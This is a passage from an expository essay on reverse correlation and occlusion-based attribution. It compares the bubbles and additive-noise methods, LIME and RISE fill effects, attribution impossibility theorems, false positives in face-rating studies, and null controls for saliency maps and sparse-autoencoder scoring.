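The observer therefore reacts to the dots like a linear observer whose template is T ∘ X, blurred once. Averaging the dots by response would recover that blurred template. But the experimenter averages the mask, which is itself a blurred version of the dots, and this adds a second blur. When the image is Y, a correct answer needs a low sum instead of a high one, so the sign flips. Combining the correct trials for both images gives

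E[B] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ (T ∘ (X − Y))

where B is the bubbles image and u and v are constants. The derivation assumes that the observer gives both answers equally often, that the weighted sum varies equally for both images, and that no single pixel has much influence.

Suppose the template is (2, 1), image X is (1, 1) and image Y is (0, 1), with each number standing for a large group of pixels. The signal difference, X − Y, is (1, 0). Leaving out the blur and the constants, the methods give these pictures:

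| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 2 | 1 |
| Bubbles | 2 | 0 |
| Occluding parts of X | 2 | 1 |
| Occluding parts of Y | 0 | 1 |

The second group does not appear in the bubbles image even though the observer uses it. Uncovering it always pushes the answer towards X, which raises accuracy when the image is X and lowers it equally when the image is Y. For a linear observer, the bubbles image is the occlusion map of X minus that of Y.

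The occlusion rows follow from subtraction. If a linear unit has the score w·x, setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the input. RISE gives the same product plus a constant. Its masks are small random grids that Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge smoothly and shift at random. The map of a linear unit is therefore also blurred twice, by the same algebra as in the bubbles experiment.

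If the experimenter fills the pixel with a value c instead of zero, the linear model's output changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − c). Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME returns the sum of these products over each patch, and confirmed it on a handwritten digit. LIME gave a coefficient of zero to one patch where the model had large weights, because the patch and the fill were both entirely black.

The fill can therefore determine whether a feature appears. Suppose a linear unit detects a dark pupil and has a weight of −5 on a pixel whose brightness is 0. Filling that pixel with black gives it an importance of 0, grey gives 2.5 and white gives 5. By default, LIME fills each patch with its own average color. A patch of uniform red then gets an importance of zero for any network, because the fill leaves the image unchanged.

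For a linear observer, the bubbles image omits any input that is identical in both signals. This is a fault if you want to know which inputs affect the response, but not if you want to know where the evidence is. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes LIME and several other attribution methods for the opposite behavior, giving importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the target. The disturbance sensor in the earlier brain-signal example is one of these inputs, which are called suppressor variables.

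Gosselin and Schyns described their method as finding the overlap between the information an observer represents and the information available in the images. Murray and Gold's formula makes this description exact for linear observers, where the template is what the observer represents and the signal difference is what is available. The formula also implies that we can calculate the bubbles image from a classification image, but not the reverse.

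Gosselin and Schyns replied that one could recover the template by using single-pixel bubbles and dividing the result by the signal difference. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, answered that people often use places where the difference is zero, such as the fixed line in the vernier task, and dividing by zero can't recover the template there. Where the difference is small, division magnifies the random error. If a pixel has a hundredth of the largest difference, division magnifies its error a hundred times as much as the error at the pixel with the largest difference.

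The formula can fail in the vernier task. If a person judges the other line by comparing it with the fixed one, a bubbles image could show the fixed line as helpful, although the signal difference there is zero. That person isn't behaving like a linear observer, and Murray and Gold's analysis doesn't cover this case.

### Do people change strategy when they see fragments?

Murray and Gold's more serious objection was that people may do a task differently when they see only fragments. They tested this with four discs, each with a wedge cut out, at the corners of an imaginary square. When the wedges face inwards, people see the edges of a square across the gaps between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and people had to say which. In a second version, all the wedges faced the same way, so no square appeared.

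Gold and colleagues had already tested both the illusory square and the fragmented version with additive noise. With the illusory square, people used one or two whole vertical sides, including the empty gaps. With the fragmented version, all three people used only one disc, and a later experiment found the same in five more.

Murray and Gold then had three students do the task through bubbles, each in two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. The students saw an average of 30 bubbles per trial, which kept them at about 71% correct. In the fragmented version, every student's picture now showed two or three discs. With the illusory square, one student relied on a single disc instead of a whole side, and the gaps were blank in all three students' pictures.

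The blank gaps aren't evidence of a changed strategy, because a hole over an empty area reveals nothing and can't affect the answer. The extra discs are better evidence. Murray and Gold used their formula to predict, from the earlier classification images, what the bubbles images would look like if people hadn't changed strategy. For the fragmented version, the predicted image contained one disc.

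This comparison was between different people, and the discs in the bubbles experiment were larger, white instead of black, and turned by 10 degrees instead of 1.75. Murray and Gold report getting the original noise results with large white discs turned by up to 8 degrees, so the differences in the display are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. But "changing strategy" is somewhat ambiguous. If someone always follows the rule "use the top left disc unless it is hidden", their image would show one disc in additive noise and several through bubbles. The bubbles image would misrepresent how they judge the whole display, even though their rule stayed the same.

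Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem in their 2001 paper. They compared how well people recognized whole faces, faces that showed only the regions the bubbles experiment had marked as helpful, and faces that showed only the other regions. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with the whole face, and much worse with the rest. Murray and Gold objected that the experiment gave all three kinds of picture the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast when shown alone than they did in a whole face. They also argued that if a face contains several redundant features, of which people normally use one or two, showing all of them would produce good performance even if the map had marked too many.

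In their 2003 reply, Gosselin and Schyns argued that the linear model was too narrow to set rules for research on how people categorize images. They reported that bubbles and additive noise revealed roughly similar strategies in a face identification task. In another face experiment, the contrast energy people needed fell linearly as the number of bubbles rose, which they took as a sign of a constant strategy. They also pointed out that everyday objects often hide parts of one another.

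Murray and Gold answered that many nonlinear observers are nearly linear over a narrow range of stimuli, and that their analysis applies to any representation in which the decision is a weighted sum, not just to pixels. They argued that Gosselin and Schyns had miscalculated the classification image for the face task. When several faces share one response, an observer may hold a separate template for each face, so the noise must be averaged separately for each face. The experiment behind the contrast result used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, whereas earlier studies had used around 25 medium-sized ones. With hundreds of tiny holes, every large feature is partly visible on every trial, so people have little reason to switch between features. Finally, showing that bubbles leave the strategy unchanged in one task doesn't refute evidence that they change it in another.

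That last point is right, but the disc task shows only that bubbles can mislead, not that they misled anyone about faces. Murray and Gold's defense of additive noise also has a weakness. They argued that the noise doesn't change people's strategies, because the contrast people need rises linearly with noise power. Neri later found that people's templates differed between kinds of additive noise and sharpened as contrast fell. Additive noise is probably less disruptive than covering most of the picture, but it can still affect the templates it is used to measure.

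Later evidence on faces gives the bubbles method some support. In *When less is more* (Royer, Blais, Gosselin and colleagues, 2015), people who were better at processing whole faces needed fewer bubbles (r = −0.79, or −0.72 after controlling for general visual and cognitive ability). This is good evidence that the two tasks draw on a shared ability, but it doesn't show that people use the same parts of the face in both. Someone good at recognizing faces might use one pair of features on a whole face and a wider range when only fragments are visible, and still do well at both.

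The exchange didn't settle what a bubbles image measures for nonlinear observers, about which Murray and Gold wrote that nothing was known, or in how many tasks masking changes observers' strategies. To avoid changing strategies, they proposed multiplying each pixel's contrast by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. Every part of the image would stay visible, and for a linear observer the method would still recover the template multiplied by the signal difference. Gosselin and Schyns's tiny bubbles are a similar idea, so the two sides disagreed more about the method's existing results than about how to improve it.

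### A fixed network can still give a misleading map

A network can follow the same kind of conditional rule as the person who uses the top left disc unless it is hidden, even though its weights stay fixed when an image is masked. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two matches, 0.9 for a dog's ears and 0.8 for its tail, and hiding either part sets its match to zero. Hiding only the tail doesn't change the score. But if we hide each part independently half the time, the unweighted LIME formula gives the ears a credit of 0.5 and the tail 0.4. The tail's credit comes from the images in which the ears are hidden.

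Random masks also fail to distinguish a network that needs either of two patches from one that needs both, just as additive noise gave the same picture for the earlier maximum and minimum units. LIME gives each patch a coefficient of 1/2 in both cases. Hiding one patch at a time distinguishes them, because the response disappears only if the network needs both. More generally, Garreau and Mardaoui found that when a shape detector needs a shape spread over p patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). A patch that contains the whole shape gets 1, but if the shape is split over four patches, each gets only 1/8. The way LIME happens to divide the photograph therefore affects how important the shape looks.

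A photograph with black squares on it is also unlike anything in a network's training data, so the network may respond to the squares. People share this problem only in part. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a classifier might call a balloon. They avoided hiding pixels independently, in part because slight changes in pixel values can cause large changes in a network's score.

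Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much this matters by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches in photographs and giving the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With a quarter of each photograph hidden, the network's answers had largely lost any relation to the original content. With half hidden, they shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were hidden first, so the loss of useful information can't be the main cause.

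They then made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colors and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colors. The maps agreed barely more than random maps would. They also ran a common test that hides the top-ranked patches and measures how soon the prediction changes. The network's own map did about as well as one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different type of network, and a random one. Petsiuk and colleagues judged RISE partly by a similar test that replaced important pixels with a constant value. Good scores on such a test may therefore depend partly on the fill as well as on the map.

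Vision transformers don't need a fill, because they process an image as a set of patches, and patches can be left out altogether. Convolutional networks don't allow this. When Jain and colleagues removed patches from the input to a small vision transformer, its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. In the hiding test, the transformer's own LIME map now beat the other three. Its maps were also perfectly consistent across fill colors, but only trivially, since there was no fill, so the hiding test is better evidence.

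Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions for much longer as patches disappeared, while the transformer hardly changed. Retraining makes masked images familiar, but the experimenter is now studying a different network. In 2018 Hooker and colleagues used the same idea in ROAR, a test of attribution methods that blacks out pixels and retrains copies of the model. Suppose the original network recognizes dogs by their ears, although tails would work equally well. If we hide the ears and retrain, the new network can learn to use tails and be just as accurate. The ears would then look unimportant, even though the original network depended on them. In Gosselin and Schyns's terms, retraining measures the information available in the images, not the information that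 the original network used.

No fill color solves this in general. When Petsiuk and colleagues added pixels back, they used a blurred image as the background because it creates fewer false edges. When they removed pixels, they used a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred regions from their surroundings. A map shows the effect of replacing parts of the image with a particular fill, so it is incomplete unless the fill is reported with it.

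### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on integrated gradients and SHAP, two popular methods that also compare an image with some alternative. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often plain black, to the actual image, and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME is closely related to integrated gradients in smooth networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the top five patches from LIME and integrated gradients was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much deeper InceptionV3, where chance would give about 0.05.

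The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of changes of interest, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

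Suppose a network takes a single pixel as input and outputs 0 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 1 at the actual brightness of 1. Completeness then requires the pixel's attribution to be 1. If the output rises steadily between those points, making the pixel slightly brighter than 1 raises the output. If the output instead climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1, the same change lowers it. The attribution is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show how a small change in brightness would affect the output.

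Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to tests that use only the attribution to classify a network as sensitive or insensitive to a pixel. If a test detects every sensitive network with a probability of at least 80%, there are insensitive networks that it misclassifies with a probability of 80% or arbitrarily close to it. Ignoring the network and answering "sensitive" 80% of the time would do as well. The same holds for tests of whether raising or lowering an input would raise the output.

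The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, RISE or patch-based LIME, because these aren't complete in general. But they also can't distinguish the two networks in the one-pixel example, since turning the pixel black lowers the output by 1 in both. That correctly measures the effect of turning the pixel black, but not the effect of small changes.

The result concerns the worst case, so the methods can still work in some settings. They identify the weights of linear models, and for sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably separates sensitive networks from insensitive ones. Someone might also know enough about how a network was trained to exclude the troublesome cases. To see whether the failures are rare, Bilodeau and colleagues studied very simple one-input functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a random coefficient a. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the attribution had the wrong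 sign for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian noise sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image tests changed individual pixels, which may matter very little on their own, so they are weaker evidence about maps of whole patches.

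Correlated inputs make attribution difficult even for simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can't represent some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked by computer in Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. If two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, a single ranking can't be faithful to both models unless it leaves that pair unranked. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, which is a reason to hide patches instead of single pixels.

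Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then trying it many times. If a network's output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test never gives a false positive and detects over 90% of sensitive networks. For a single pixel, their formula gives a detection rate of 92% after five evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test works for a suspicious watermark but not for every part of a photograph at once.

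## Can a convincing image appear when there is no template behind it?

Two years after introducing bubbles, Gosselin and Schyns had three observers each judge whether the letter S was present in 20,000 fields of white noise (*Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, 2003). They told the observers that half of the fields contained an S, but none did. The observers firmly believed that they saw it. In a second experiment, people saw a smile on a face in the same way.

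Gosselin and Schyns computed a classification image from the answers and smoothed out the fine detail, and the result looked like an S. That shape can't have come from the display. An S can emerge reliably only if people say "yes" slightly more often when the noise resembles one.

The resemblance in any one field is far too weak to see. In white noise of 50 by 50 pixels, the cosine between a random field and a fixed pattern is typically about 0.02, positive or negative. If a linear observer responds "yes" half the time, the "yes" fields have an average cosine of only 0.016 with the template. The experiment therefore found a template even though there was no signal, and the picture shows what people expected to see.

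Gosselin and Schyns also interpreted the pictures as representations in memory, but this interpretation is less certain. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) point out in *Faces in the mist* that people who know the exact target may adopt a search strategy specific to it. Someone who looked only for the middle stroke of the S would produce a picture of that stroke, even if they remembered the whole letter well.

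Rieth and colleagues asked 699 students to detect any face, or any letter, in the same 480 images of random dark blobs. Training began with real targets, which became fainter and then disappeared without warning. In the noise-only trials that followed, the students reported a target 32–36% of the time. The average image for letters had dark patches near the center, while the average image for faces had patches scattered across it, more of them on the left. When the researchers drew an oval on every image, the average for faces showed eyes, a nose and a mouth. The oval was identical on every trial, so it couldn't have added those features to the average. More likely, it showed the students where a face should be, so that their templates lined up.

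With only 480 noise images, an accidental pattern in the images could also be mistaken for a template. To check for this, Rieth and colleagues showed some students the same images upside down. A bias caused by the images would have turned with them, but the leftward bias for faces did not.

The number of "yes" answers is weak evidence of whether there is a template. Discover magazine described a 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns in which five people each viewed more than 10,000 noise images and reported faces in 44% of them. People who expect a face half the time may say "yes" about that often. In *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) replaced the promise of faces on half the trials with an instruction to report a face only if one seemed to be there. The evidence that this reduced reports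 was very weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favor of a difference.

The average image is better evidence than the number of reports. As the blog cogsci.nl noted about the 2012 experiment, random key presses would have produced a uniform image instead of a face. But this is strictly true only with infinitely many trials, and most studies of face judgments use a few hundred.

### Rescaling makes random answers visible

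If someone chooses at random on 400 trials, the average of the chosen noise fields has one-twentieth of the contrast of a single field, because random contrast shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. On a face, that would be almost invisible. But in the standard procedure, described in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019), researchers stretch the average to match the range of brightness in the base face before combining the two. This can make an image from random answers look as bold as one from consistent answers.

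When random noise is added to a base face, a dark patch above the eyes looks like a frown, and a bright patch on a cheek changes the cheek's apparent shape. Brinkman and colleagues warn that every experiment of this kind produces an image, so researchers can easily read meaning into noise. Independent raters can make the same mistake. Their ratings also depend on the other images in the set, because a male face looks different among female faces than among other male faces.

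### Why one picture per group isn't enough

Researchers who study social judgments often use a two-phase procedure. First, people create classification images of, say, a typical member of some group. Then other people rate the images without knowing what they represent. Many studies combine the choices of everyone in a condition into a single image, so the raters see only one image per condition.

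For example, Bierwiaczonek, Waldzus and van der Zee (2021), in *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, asked whether foreign students who adapt poorly to Portugal picture the Portuguese less favorably. They divided 118 students into three groups by how well they had adapted. On each of 50 trials, each student chose the more typically Portuguese face, and the researchers made one image per group. Fifty Portuguese students then rated the three images on positive traits from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.37 for the low-adaptation group's image, 4.95 for the moderate group's and 4.67 for the high group's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

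That test treats the raters as a sample but the images as fixed, so it supports the claim that Portuguese students see these three pictures differently. But the research question is about foreign students, and each group of them contributed only one picture. A different 39 poorly adapted students would have produced a different picture, and the test doesn't account for that variation.

Recruiting new raters doesn't solve the problem. A second sample of Portuguese students ranked the same images in the same order, with averages of 4.03, 4.73 and 4.43, but a face that looks friendly because of a chance patch of noise will look friendly to the next 50 raters too. Recruiting new image creators is a much better test. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues did this in two further studies, which also linked poor adaptation to more negative images.

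Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, identified this as a source of false positives. A simple calculation shows how serious it can be. Suppose two groups both answer at random, so any difference between their images is an accident. Let τ be the standard deviation of that accidental difference in average ratings, and let s be the standard deviation, from one rater to the next, of the difference between their ratings of the two images. With n raters, the usual test statistic has a variance of

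1 + nτ²/s²

instead of 1. If τ is a fifth of s, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them this often:

| Raters | False positives |
|---|---|
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 200 | 51% |
| 400 | 63% |

These figures come from the formula, not from Cone and colleagues' simulations, and they depend on the assumed ratio of τ to s. Whatever the ratio, more raters make a false positive more likely because they measure the accidental difference more precisely. More image creators don't necessarily help either. Averaging their random answers brings the noise closer to grey, but rescaling restores its contrast.

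The remedy is to have raters judge a separate image from each person. Lick, Carpinella and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, did this with 36 people who chose the more female of two noisy bodies. They also made a "not-female" image from each person's rejected pictures. Since each pair consisted of a noise pattern and its negative, the average noise in one image is the negative of the average noise in the other, even if the person chose at random. Raters could therefore find the two images very different without any template behind them. A better test is whether raters can tell which image is the woman, and they could do so with images from only 100 trials.

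*De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations* (Elderkin and Todd, 2026) shows how to handle the problem on a larger scale. The study kept the images from 527 students separate, after each student had completed 400 trials picturing an autistic or neurotypical man or woman. Another 573 students each rated 50 or 51 of these images. The analysis used mixed-effects models, which can treat both images and raters as samples from larger populations. The paper includes group averages only as illustrations.

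On a 7-point scale, raters gave images of autistic women an average femininity of 2.92, compared with 4.31 for neurotypical women. Random choices wouldn't produce such a gap across hundreds of separate images. The meaning of the images is less clear. When asked directly, the image creators described autistic women as more childlike than neurotypical women (60 compared with 82 on a scale where 100 is fully adult), but raters found the images of autistic women more adult (89 compared with 71). Raters also felt much colder towards the images of autistic women, so perhaps a harsher face looks older.

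*How do people perceive listeners?* (2025) still follows the older practice, using one image of a good listener and one of a bad listener, with 385 raters. It acknowledges the concern about false positives but responds that many studies have reproduced such effects with images from smaller subgroups. Those replications suggest that many published effects are real, but they can't show that the difference between these two images is real.

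### Measuring whether someone answered consistently

Brinkman and colleagues developed a score, infoVal, that doesn't depend on raters. It relies on the length of a classification image, treated as a list of pixel values. If p̄ᵢ is the average of the chosen noise at pixel i, the length is

x = √(Σ p̄ᵢ²)

When someone chooses at random, the noise fields largely cancel and x is small. Consistent choices share a direction, so they add up and x is larger. To find out what chance alone produces, the researchers simulate 10,000 people who choose randomly between the same pairs of images. The score is

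infoVal = (x − median of simulated lengths) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the simulated lengths from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the lengths follow a bell curve, so the score works much like a z-score. Brinkman and colleagues treat a score above 1.96 as evidence that the answers weren't random.

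They tested the score on simulated people who tried to pick the brighter of two images but answered some trials at random. But their code didn't match their formula. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the code added up the absolute pixel values instead of using the formula for x, and left out the constant 1.4826. The missing constant caused most of the error. The table shows how often the score exceeded 1.96 in 1,000 simulated experiments of 1,000 trials each.

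| Trials answered at random | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.5% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| 87.5% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Although 5% of a bell curve lies beyond ±1.96, only half of that lies above 1.96. A cutoff of 1.96 should therefore give a false positive rate of 2.5%, not the 5% that Brinkman and colleagues had aimed for and that the published 4.8% seemed to confirm. The correct score is stricter still, so it rarely produces false positives but misses more weak signals.

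Brinkman and colleagues also had 62 people in a laboratory and 89 online choose the more male or more female face on 1,000 trials. The average score was 3.9 in the laboratory and 2.9 online, and 68% and 54% of participants, respectively, scored above 1.96. These figures presumably contain the same error. Correcting the averages by dividing them by 1.4826 gives about 2.6 and 2.0, so the average online score would barely pass the 1.96 threshold. Many individual images could therefore be mostly noise, even after 1,000 trials on a very familiar distinction.

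The score did track other signs of quality, and a missing constant doesn't affect those relationships. The score accounted for 36% of the variation in how masculine or feminine raters found the images. Among 67 people who repeated the task a few days later, it accounted for 63% of the variation in how closely their two images matched.

A participant can score high by choosing consistently, even without the template the researcher asked about. The simulated participants had no template of a man or a woman, but they scored very well by choosing the brighter image. A real participant who did the same when asked for the more trustworthy face would also score well. A low score is ambiguous too, because Brinkman and colleagues note that it may come from someone who paid attention but has no clear mental image of the category.

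### Would a meaningless unit look just as good?

In feature visualization, the optimizer always returns a picture, whether or not the unit corresponds to anything we could name. If the realism comes from a generator or a fixed natural spectrum, the picture will also look fairly natural for any unit. As with the base face in reverse correlation, viewers may then think that structure supplied by the experimenter came from the unit.

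One check is to run the same optimization on a direction with randomly chosen weights. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than individual neurons. Suppose viewers can name a concept for 70% of a layer's neurons and 50% of random directions. The evidence that individual neurons are special is then the 20-percentage-point difference, not the 70%.

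A random direction in a trained network still mixes features that the network learned, so it isn't a complete null. To find out whether the picture depends on training at all, we have to randomize the network's weights.

### What happened when researchers randomized the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution maps by replacing the weights of a trained classifier's output layer with random numbers, then doing the same to each layer below, down to the input. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. A map that depends on what the network learned should change substantially.

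The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a later layer, passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on its way back through the network, failed. Randomizing the higher layers barely changed its maps, even though those layers turn shapes and textures into a decision about the class. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods still produced maps that clearly outlined the object. They pointed out that a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without a network.

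These results made many researchers distrust maps that merely looked right, but the test also has problems. Sundararajan and Taly replied the same year in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They argued that integrated gradients appeared insensitive because the test ignored the signs of the attributions and counted pixels whose attribution is zero because they match the baseline. After they corrected both, the maps from trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

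A linear example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are ink, with a value of 1, the rest are 0, and a unit's map multiplies each pixel by its weight. If two units have unrelated weights that are normally distributed around zero, their signed maps have an expected correlation of zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to about 0.58, because both maps are blank wherever the image is blank. The shared outline comes from the image, but a viewer could easily take it as evidence that the two units use the same features.

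Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task can also distort the results of such checks. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a map from almost any network may highlight it, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network. In their experiments on simple tasks they designed, some of the original conclusions appeared to result from the tasks rather than the attribution methods.

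Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its original structure. They also showed that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. At the extreme, a method that ignores the network and generates new random noise each time would pass perfectly, because no two of its maps would match.

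So a map that barely changes after randomization is suspect, provided the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values and a faithful map would have changed. Passing this test is much weaker evidence, because it shows that the map depends on something that was randomized but not that it describes the dependence correctly.

### Untrained language models can score well too

The same problem appeared with sparse autoencoders. They produce far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often use automated scoring. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes it. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the score measures the accuracy of those predictions.

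In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to transformers with random weights. The features they found had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers, across layers and model sizes. Other common measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

Even an untrained transformer gives each word a distinctive pattern of activity, and its random layers preserve much of that information. An autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", for example. The description "the word Tuesday" would predict that feature's activity almost perfectly and so score very well.

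That description would also be true, since the feature does respond to "Tuesday". Unlike reading a personality into a random face, the error here would be to conclude from the score that training had taught the network a concept of days of the week. Like infoVal, the score detects a regularity but doesn't show whether it is the one we care about. The result doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. A trained model may well contain more abstract features that get similar scores, but to show this, researchers need a measure on which the trained model does better than the random one.

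### A null control for each method

The natural control for a classification image keeps the noise fields and replaces the answers with coin tosses. The random images must be smoothed and rescaled in the same way as the real ones. infoVal automates part of this, and the software package many face researchers use now includes the corrected version. Older pixel and cluster tests can also show where an image contains signal, but Brinkman and colleagues note that they require assumptions about the signal's size and spread. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* describes checks of the reliability and validity of face images as still rare.

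Two-phase studies need separate images from each participant, and it would help to mix in images from simulated random responders. Raters would then judge real and random images in the same context, which would show how much personality they read into noise. Using separate images is already established but not universal. Random responders appear mainly in computer simulations.

Feature visualization needs two controls, one using random directions and the other using a network with random weights. Both should use the same optimizer, starting images and prior as the original visualization, and viewers shouldn't know which pictures are which. Researchers have compared neurons with random directions, but published pictures don't routinely come with either control.

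Weight randomization is much more common for attribution maps. Binder and colleagues complained that people often treat it as the only criterion for accepting or rejecting a method. The test should include a map made without any network, such as an edge detector's output, and the comparison should preserve the signs of the attributions. For sparse autoencoders, the corresponding control is to train a new autoencoder on a randomized copy of the model and repeat the entire scoring procedure. This takes about as much work as the original analysis, and researchers don't yet routinely report it with interpretability scores.

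## What has reverse correlation shown when run on neural networks?

We can sometimes check a network's classification image against the right answer, which we can't do with a person's. The easiest case is logistic regression. It computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class, adds a constant and picks the class with the highest total, so its weights are its templates. Borji and Lin trained such a classifier on handwritten digits, and it labeled 92.46% of new digits correctly. They fed it a million 28-by-28-pixel images of white noise and averaged the images it assigned to each digit.

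They tested how much information the ten averages contained by using each one as a template and giving each test digit the label of the template with the highest weighted sum. They repeated this with the classifier's true weights, the average training image of each digit, and classification images from a small convolutional network that labeled 99.2% of digits correctly.

| Templates | Test digits labeled correctly |
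|---|---|
| True weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |
| Average training images | 63.1% |
| Classification images of the logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Classification images of the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The true weights score 83.8% in the template test instead of 92.46%, presumably because the test leaves out the constants. A perfect estimate of the weights would also score 83.8%, and the classification images score 36 percentage points lower than that.

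### Why a million images missed the known weights

The shortfall is surprising because a million trials should be plenty for 784 pixels. For a linear observer who says "yes" half the time, the expected value at a typical pixel would be about 28 times its random error. The following explanation is an inference from the mathematics, not a published finding.

A digit classifier chooses among ten answers, not two. If its scores are linear and the noise is white and Gaussian, Stein's lemma gives the average noise for digit k as

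mₖ = (σ²/pₖ) Σⱼ cₖⱼ (wₖ − wⱼ)

Here pₖ is the share of noise fields that the classifier labels k, and wₖ is the template for k. The number cₖⱼ is never negative and grows with the amount of noise that falls near the boundary between k and j. Each average is therefore a mixture of differences between templates, and its contrast depends on how the classifier divides up the noise.

Suppose a classifier labels 10% of the noise images as digit A, 0.1% as B and the rest as C. The averages for A and B then point roughly along w_A − w_C and w_B − w_C. If those two differences have the same length, the average for A is 1.75σ long and the average for B is 3.37σ long, because noise has to be more unusual to be labeled B. Suppose a test image then scores 1 point higher for A than for C, and 0.6 points higher for B than for C. With the true weights, A has the highest score. With the averages, A's total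 is proportional to 1 × 1.75 = 1.75 and B's to 0.6 × 3.37 = 2.02, so the image is labeled B, and using more noise wouldn't correct the error.

It isn't clear how unevenly the logistic regression divided the noise, but the convolutional network labeled most of it "8", so uneven divisions happen. Recording the ten scores instead of the winning label would avoid the problem, because the covariance of a linear score with white noise is exactly proportional to the score's weights. I therefore think the 36-point gap comes mainly from the use of labels and raw contrasts, not from reverse correlation itself.

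### Legible pictures can be worse templates

The convolutional network's averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, while those of the logistic regression didn't look like digits at all. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features in the same way as human vision. But when used to classify digits, the recognizable averages were correct 25.8% of the time and the unrecognizable ones 47.6%, so how recognizable an average looked was a poor guide to how much it had captured. A more mundane explanation for the recognizable averages is that convolution and pooling make a network respond similarly to neighboring pixels, which would smooth the averages, and people find smooth pictures easier to read.

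Borji and Lin also fed the averages back into the convolutional network. It labeled all of them correctly except the 8, which it labeled a 2. If a classifier picks the highest of several linear scores, and "8" scores highest on every image in a set, then "8" must also score highest on their average. So unless Borji and Lin rescaled the average first, the network can't be choosing between linear scores, even if its averages look like templates.

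With CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the averages resembled none of the classes. They still classified 23.71% of test photographs correctly, not far below the 28.69% for the average training images. Noise built from the statistics of the training images raised accuracy on digits from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 21.67%. Some of the improvement on digits may come from the structure of the noise rather than the network.

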